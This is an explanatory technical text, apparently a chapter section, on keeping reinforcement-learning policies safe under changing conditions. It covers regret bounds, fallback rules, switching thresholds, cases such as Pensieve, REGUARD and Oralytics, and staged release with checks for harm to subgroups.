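Even an ideal learner needs time to notice a change and find a better action. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines dynamic regret as the total difference in reward between the best policy at each moment and the policy in use. In effect, this is the recoverable loss added up over time.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, prove a limit on how small regret can be. Their learner makes *T* decisions, each time choosing one of *K* actions (*K* ≥ 2). Each reward is 0 or 1, and there are no states. The learner sees only the reward for the action it took and isn't told when or how the average rewards change.

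The amount of change, *V*, is a sum over all decisions. Each decision contributes the largest change in any action's average reward since the one before. If the total may be as large as *V*, and *V* lies between 1/*K* and *T*/*K*, then for every learner there is some pattern of change that makes

dynamic regret ≥ C (K V)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

where *C* is a positive constant that does not depend on *K*, *V* or *T*.

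*Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) outlines why. With two actions, 100,000 decisions and a total change of 10, the decisions can be divided into periods of about 585. In each period, one action is better by about 0.058, and the better action may switch without warning when the period ends. By the sample-size formula for reward tests, detecting this difference reliably would require about 1,150 trials of each action, far more than one period allows. Every learner therefore often picks the worse action, and what it learned in one period does not help in the next.

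Because of the cube root, eight times as much change doubles the bound. If users change at a steady rate, *V* grows in proportion to *T*, and so does the regret, so the average loss per decision never disappears, however long the policy learns. Slowing the change a thousandfold reduces the bound on that loss by only a factor of ten. Besbes and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to the bound. When there are only a few abrupt changes, regret can grow more slowly, roughly with the square root of *T*, as it does when nothing changes.

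Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, extend the result to reinforcement learning in episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions. The worst-case regret is then at least of the order of

(S A Δ)^(1/3) H^(2/3) T^(2/3)

where Δ measures the total change in both rewards and transitions. A service with eight times as many states therefore has twice the bound. Their algorithm discards what it has learned at planned intervals and comes within a factor of about *H*^(1/3) of the best possible result. Ignoring change can be far more costly. *Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) finds that a learner unaware of the change can have regret proportional to *T* even when the total change is as small as about 1/√*T*.

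These bounds describe the worst case, and because their constants are unspecified, an operator can't use them to predict a loss in dollars or missed calls. The proof also relies on each new period being unrelated to earlier ones. When old conditions return, a system with stored policies can avoid much of the loss because it only has to recognise the conditions, not relearn the best actions. Stored policies don't provide this advantage when the population is new to the system.

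## Use fallback rules and staged release

After an alarm, an operator may need weeks to find the cause, collect data, and train and test a new policy. Something has to make the decisions in the meantime. The operator can leave the current policy in charge or choose one of these options:

| What runs | When it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed rule | The learned policy may be doing harm | Gives up the policy's advantage wherever it still works |
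| The last stable policy | The trouble began with a new release | Learned from even older users |
| The learned policy, with limits on its actions | Only some actions or situations are risky | Covers only the risks that someone foresaw |

A fallback policy is a simpler, trusted rule that replaces the learned policy when the learned policy is in doubt. In the EURECOM system, this happens after an alarm from the Composite Drift Index. Switching to the fallback can reduce reward. Suppose the prompting app's fallback is to send nothing, which earns 0. If the share of responsive users has fallen from 80% to 50%, prompting everyone still earns 0.20 per decision, and the app loses that reward by switching. If the share has fallen to 30%, prompting everyone loses 0.12 per decision, and switching avoids that loss.

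A poor fallback can do more harm than having none. In *SafeExplorer* (2026), a recovery controller takes over from a simulated robot's learning policy to prevent falls. For one walking robot, training with poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as training without a recovery controller. The paper recommends measuring how often such a controller succeeds before relying on it. In a service, the fixed-rule group used for diagnosis can provide this measurement if it runs the fallback rule.

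The response can also be gradual. *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes narrowing the allowed actions when a signal crosses a hard limit, switching to a conservative policy if the problem persists, and requiring human approval if the risk stays high. The prompting app might first cap prompts at one a day, then switch to a fixed rule.

### Choose the switching threshold

Let *q* be the probability that the learned policy is now worse than the fallback. Let *G* be the reward that switching saves if it is worse, and *L* the reward that switching gives up if it isn't. Switching pays when

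q > L / (L + G)

If the app's responsive share is either 50% or 30%, *L* is 0.20 and *G* is 0.12, so the operator should switch only when *q* is above 62.5%. If a wrong prompt did serious harm, raising *G* to 2, the threshold would drop to 9%.

Detectors rarely report this probability, so the operator has to work out what the readings mean for performance. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) does this for a policy that helps run an electricity network. It compares the policy with a reference policy on situations held back from training, then calibrates an uncertainty threshold using the situations where the policy falls too far short of the reference. A conventional optimiser takes over when uncertainty exceeds the threshold. This is better than setting the threshold by unfamiliarity alone, since a policy may handle unfamiliar users well. The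 held-back situations should include simulated user shifts, or the threshold will reflect only the old population.

### Avoid switching back and forth

A reading that hovers around the threshold could make a service change policies every few minutes. One remedy is to wait for several alarms in a row before switching. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of three false alarms in a row is 1 in 8,000. Real checks often use overlapping data, so consecutive false alarms are more likely than this. *ANT* (2021), a video-streaming system, classifies network conditions every 20 seconds and accepts a new result only if it matches two of the previous three. Otherwise, it uses a model trained for uncertain conditions.

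Another remedy is to set a stricter threshold for returning to the learned policy than for leaving it. The app might switch to its fallback when uncertainty rises above 0.5 and switch back only when uncertainty drops below 0.3. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) builds this kind of gap between thresholds into a control system.

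A minimum stay, or dwell time, also helps. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, apply one to a delivery robot. A conventional controller takes over if the learned controller's next move would leave the region where the conventional one can keep the robot safe. It then stays in charge for at least a set time. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) gives a formula for the minimum. If a controller may at first let a disturbance grow by a factor κ, and then shrinks it by a factor ρ at each step, it should run for more than

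log κ / log(1/ρ)

steps. With κ = 4 and ρ = 0.9, that is 14 steps. No such formula exists for people, but the same reasoning applies. Lyft's measures took two or three hours to settle after each switch in its tests, and users who are tired of prompts may need weeks to recover.

While a service runs the fallback, its log no longer shows how much reward the learned policy would get, a problem that robots mostly don't have. The operator can keep the learned policy running for a small random group of users, if that is safe, or use off-policy evaluation on randomised actions.

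### A safety net for Pensieve

Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a fallback for Pensieve, the learned video-streaming policy. The fallback was a buffer-based rule, a type that delivered better picture quality than Pensieve in the Puffer trial. They used six sets of network speeds, two recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium and four artificial. They trained Pensieve on each set and tested it on all six, which gave six pairs with the same training and test set and 30 with different ones.

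They compared three signals for switching to the fallback. The first detects network speeds unlike those in training and triggers the switch after three unfamiliar readings in a row. The other two each use five neural networks trained identically except for their random starting values, discard the two most extreme outputs and measure how much the remaining three disagree. The networks are policies in the second signal and estimates of a single policy's value in the third.

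| Signal | Time per decision | Result on the 30 mismatched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar network speeds | 0.5 ms | Highest average and best worst case |
| Disagreement about value | 4 ms | Highest score on its best pair |
| Disagreement about actions | 3 ms | Average below that of random choices |

Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule in all six tests where the training and test data matched. When they didn't match, it usually lost to the rule and sometimes did worse than choosing the video quality at random. When trained on the Belgian data or on one of the artificial sets, it lost nine of ten mismatched tests. Switching to the buffer-based rule in response to any of the three signals raised Pensieve's average, median and worst scores.

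Rotman and colleagues suspect that disagreement between policies about actions worked poorly as a signal because several different policies can all be good. Such policies disagree even under familiar conditions, so the threshold has to be set high, which makes the system miss real changes. This signal also took the longest to prepare, with about eight hours of training for each policy, while the detector of unfamiliar speeds took less than eight seconds.

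The fallback lowered performance in normal conditions. On all six matched pairs, the protected versions scored between the buffer-based rule and plain Pensieve, because they sometimes switched to the rule when Pensieve was the better choice. Rotman and colleagues set the thresholds so that all three signals lowered performance by the same amount in these conditions.

The prompting app shows how to judge whether a fallback is worth its false alarms. If false alarms stop its prompts for 5% of decisions while 80% of users are responsive, the average reward falls from 0.68 to 0.646. Suppose the detector always catches a fall to 30% responsive, when stopping prompts raises the average reward by 0.12. The fallback then increases reward overall only if responsiveness is at that lower level more than about 22% of the time. If wrong prompts do more harm than assumed here, the fallback would be worthwhile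 for a much rarer problem.

The experiment ran on emulated networks and changed network speeds, not viewers' tastes. A detector that observes only network speeds would miss a change in those tastes.

### Correct only the risky decisions

*Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) presents REGUARD, which keeps the learned policy running and corrects some of its actions. REGUARD first searches for realistic conditions in which the policy does much worse than a reference. Comparing the two under the same conditions avoids counting a network failure against the policy when no policy could have handled it.

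It then compares the two controllers' decisions step by step and derives simple rules. Each rule applies to a specific risky situation and makes the policy act more cautiously or more aggressively. The correction is limited in size, and when no rule applies, the policy acts as usual.

Hè and colleagues tested Pensieve and two other policies, Sage and Park. Sage controls how fast a computer sends data, and Park chooses which server handles each job. The last column gives the worst result among the retraining methods they tried.

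| Policy | Normal gap | Gap in the difficult conditions found | Share of that gap removed in the first round | Change in the normal gap after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pensieve | 1.09 (log scale) | 4.84 (log scale) | 85.0% | +24.3% |
| Sage | 1.7% | 63.8% | 80.0% | About 15-fold |
| Park | 0.3% | 43.5% | 79.1% | +81.1% |

REGUARD's rules, by contrast, reduced the normal gap by 19% to 36%. Retraining can do harm because a neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so a change that helps in difficult conditions also alters decisions elsewhere. The damage mattered less for Park, whose gap would still be only about 0.5% after an 81% increase, than for Sage, whose gap would reach roughly 25% after a 15-fold increase. The fine-tuning used only difficult conditions, and adding normal records might have prevented some of the damage.

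The rules can also reveal what is wrong. In one test, Park sent 97.3% of small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. One of the resulting rules flags a small job as risky when a particular slow server has a backlog and a fast one has room.

A real policy could not close these gaps completely. For Pensieve, the reference is given the network speeds a few steps in advance. The protection was also weaker in some conditions found by other search methods, removing only 22% of the gap for Pensieve in one case and 36% for Park in another. An operator could apply the same idea to users by searching a simulator for populations that a policy serves badly, but the quality of the resulting rules would depend on how closely the simulated users match real ones.

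### Oralytics in operation

The toothbrushing trial Oralytics had to keep working while its policy learned from real patients. After a pilot with ten people, the main trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024. *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, written while the trial was under way, reports 70 participants, but the final number was 79. About five people joined every two weeks, and each took part for 70 days. The policy decided twice a day whether to send a prompt, and it updated every Sunday on all participants' data so far.

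The monitoring system sorted problems by severity. Red problems threatened participants or the scientific value of the data, for example when someone received far too many prompts. Yellow problems interfered with learning. Both triggered an immediate email to the engineers, but yellow ones were less urgent. Green problems needed only a record for later analysis.

The main fallback was a schedule for the full 70 days, which the system recalculated every morning. If a phone could not get a new schedule, it followed the last one it had received. Decisions for the first two weeks of a schedule used the learned policy with some estimated inputs, and later ones sent a prompt with probability 0.5. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* lists the faults that triggered fallbacks:

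| Fault | Days affected | Participants affected each day | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning service went down | 4 | 23 or 24 | Follow the last schedule on the phone |
| Database could not be read | 3 | 1, 1 and 5 | Prompt with probability 0.5 |
| App-use data missing | 8 | 1 | Store the record but do not learn from it |

The fallbacks kept prompts going without emergency changes to the algorithm, but an engineering fault still made the data from seven participants unusable.

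Gradual recruitment limited the harm an early mistake could do, because few people were in the trial at first. It also meant that the policy's population kept changing. After four weeks, the policy had no data on how people respond in their second month. At a steady five recruits every two weeks, about 25 people take part at once. By week 30, about 50 have finished, and only about a fifth of the data comes from current participants. If later recruits differ from earlier ones, a policy that weights all records equally will adjust to them slowly.

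Pooling everyone's data still seems to have been sensible. In simulations built from the trial's data, average brushing quality was 69.7 seconds with one shared policy and 69.4 with a separate policy for each person. At the 25th percentile of participants, the figures were 43.05 and 43.02, a difference well within the margin of error, so pooling did not clearly help the people who brushed least.

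### Release a new policy in stages

An operator can introduce a retrained policy in the following order:

1. **Estimate its reward from recent logs.** Off-policy evaluation can reject a bad candidate before any user meets it.
2. **Test it in a replay or simulator.** The test should cover the new population and the old one, because retraining can damage performance that used to be good.
3. **Release it to a small random group.** A second group of the same size stays on the current policy for comparison.
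4. **Compare results by user group.** The operator should choose the groups before seeing the results.
5. **Expand or roll back.** The limits that trigger a rollback should also be in writing before the release.

Tests can reject good policies too. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), a paper on managing versions of learned robot skills, reports that its release test rejects one sound candidate in five. If candidates had to pass three independent tests with that error rate, about half of the sound ones would be rejected, so a larger test may be justified when a candidate fails narrowly.

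When users share capacity, a small random release can give misleading results, so the operator should switch whole regions between policies, as Lyft did. A short release can also miss slow reactions, such as users growing tired of prompts.

### How an average gain can hide a loss

Suppose a new prompting policy helps people who work during the day but wakes night-shift workers.

| Group | Share of users | Old reward | New reward | Change |
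|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime workers | 90% | 0.20 | 0.26 | +0.06 |
| Night-shift workers | 10% | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Everyone | 100% | 0.20 | 0.234 | +0.034 |

The average rises by 17%, but one user in ten loses all the benefit. If night-shift workers grow to more than about 23% of users, the new policy becomes worse on average than the old one. If the app knows who works nights, it can use the new policy only for daytime workers, which raises the average to 0.254 without harming anyone.

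In *Should I Stop or Should I Go*, Adam, Yin and colleagues (2023) show how easily a standard safety check misses such harm. They simulated a trial with 2,000 participants and one check halfway through. The treatment harmed 10% of people and had no effect on the rest. Even when the harm was as large as one standard deviation of the outcome, the check stopped the trial less than 20% of the time.

Halfway through the trial, there are 500 people in each arm. The average harm is only 0.1 standard deviations, so the expected test score is about 1.6, and the trial stops only above 2.37. Tested alone, the harmed group has an expected score of 5, even though it has just 50 people in each arm.

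However, testing many groups raises the chance of a false alarm, just as repeated checking does. Adam and colleagues propose CLASH, a method for cases where nobody knows in advance which group is at risk. It uses each participant's characteristics to estimate the probability that the treatment harms them, then gives those with a high probability more weight in an ordinary stopping test. They prove that CLASH detects harm to a subgroup more often than the ordinary test when the sample is large enough.

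The release must also be large enough to measure results for each group of users. Suppose the app has 100,000 users and 1% of them, including about 100 night-shift workers, receive the new policy. With a standard deviation of 0.5 and a comparison group of the same size, 100 workers are just enough to detect a fall of 0.20 with 80% power. Detecting a fall of 0.10 would take about 4% of users in the release and another 4% in the comparison group.

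For this app, the written limits might look like this:

| Measure | Limit | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.05 below the current policy | Return everyone to the current policy |
| Reward in any chosen group | 0.10 below the current policy | Return that group to the current policy |
| Prompts per user | More than three a day | Cap prompts and look for a fault |
| Decisions with missing data | More than 5% | Pause the release and keep those records out of training |

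The operator should check the reward limits with a test that stays valid when repeated as data come in, and should keep both the old policy and the software that prepares its inputs ready to run. If users have changed so much that the old policy now does harm, the operator should roll back to the fixed rule instead.
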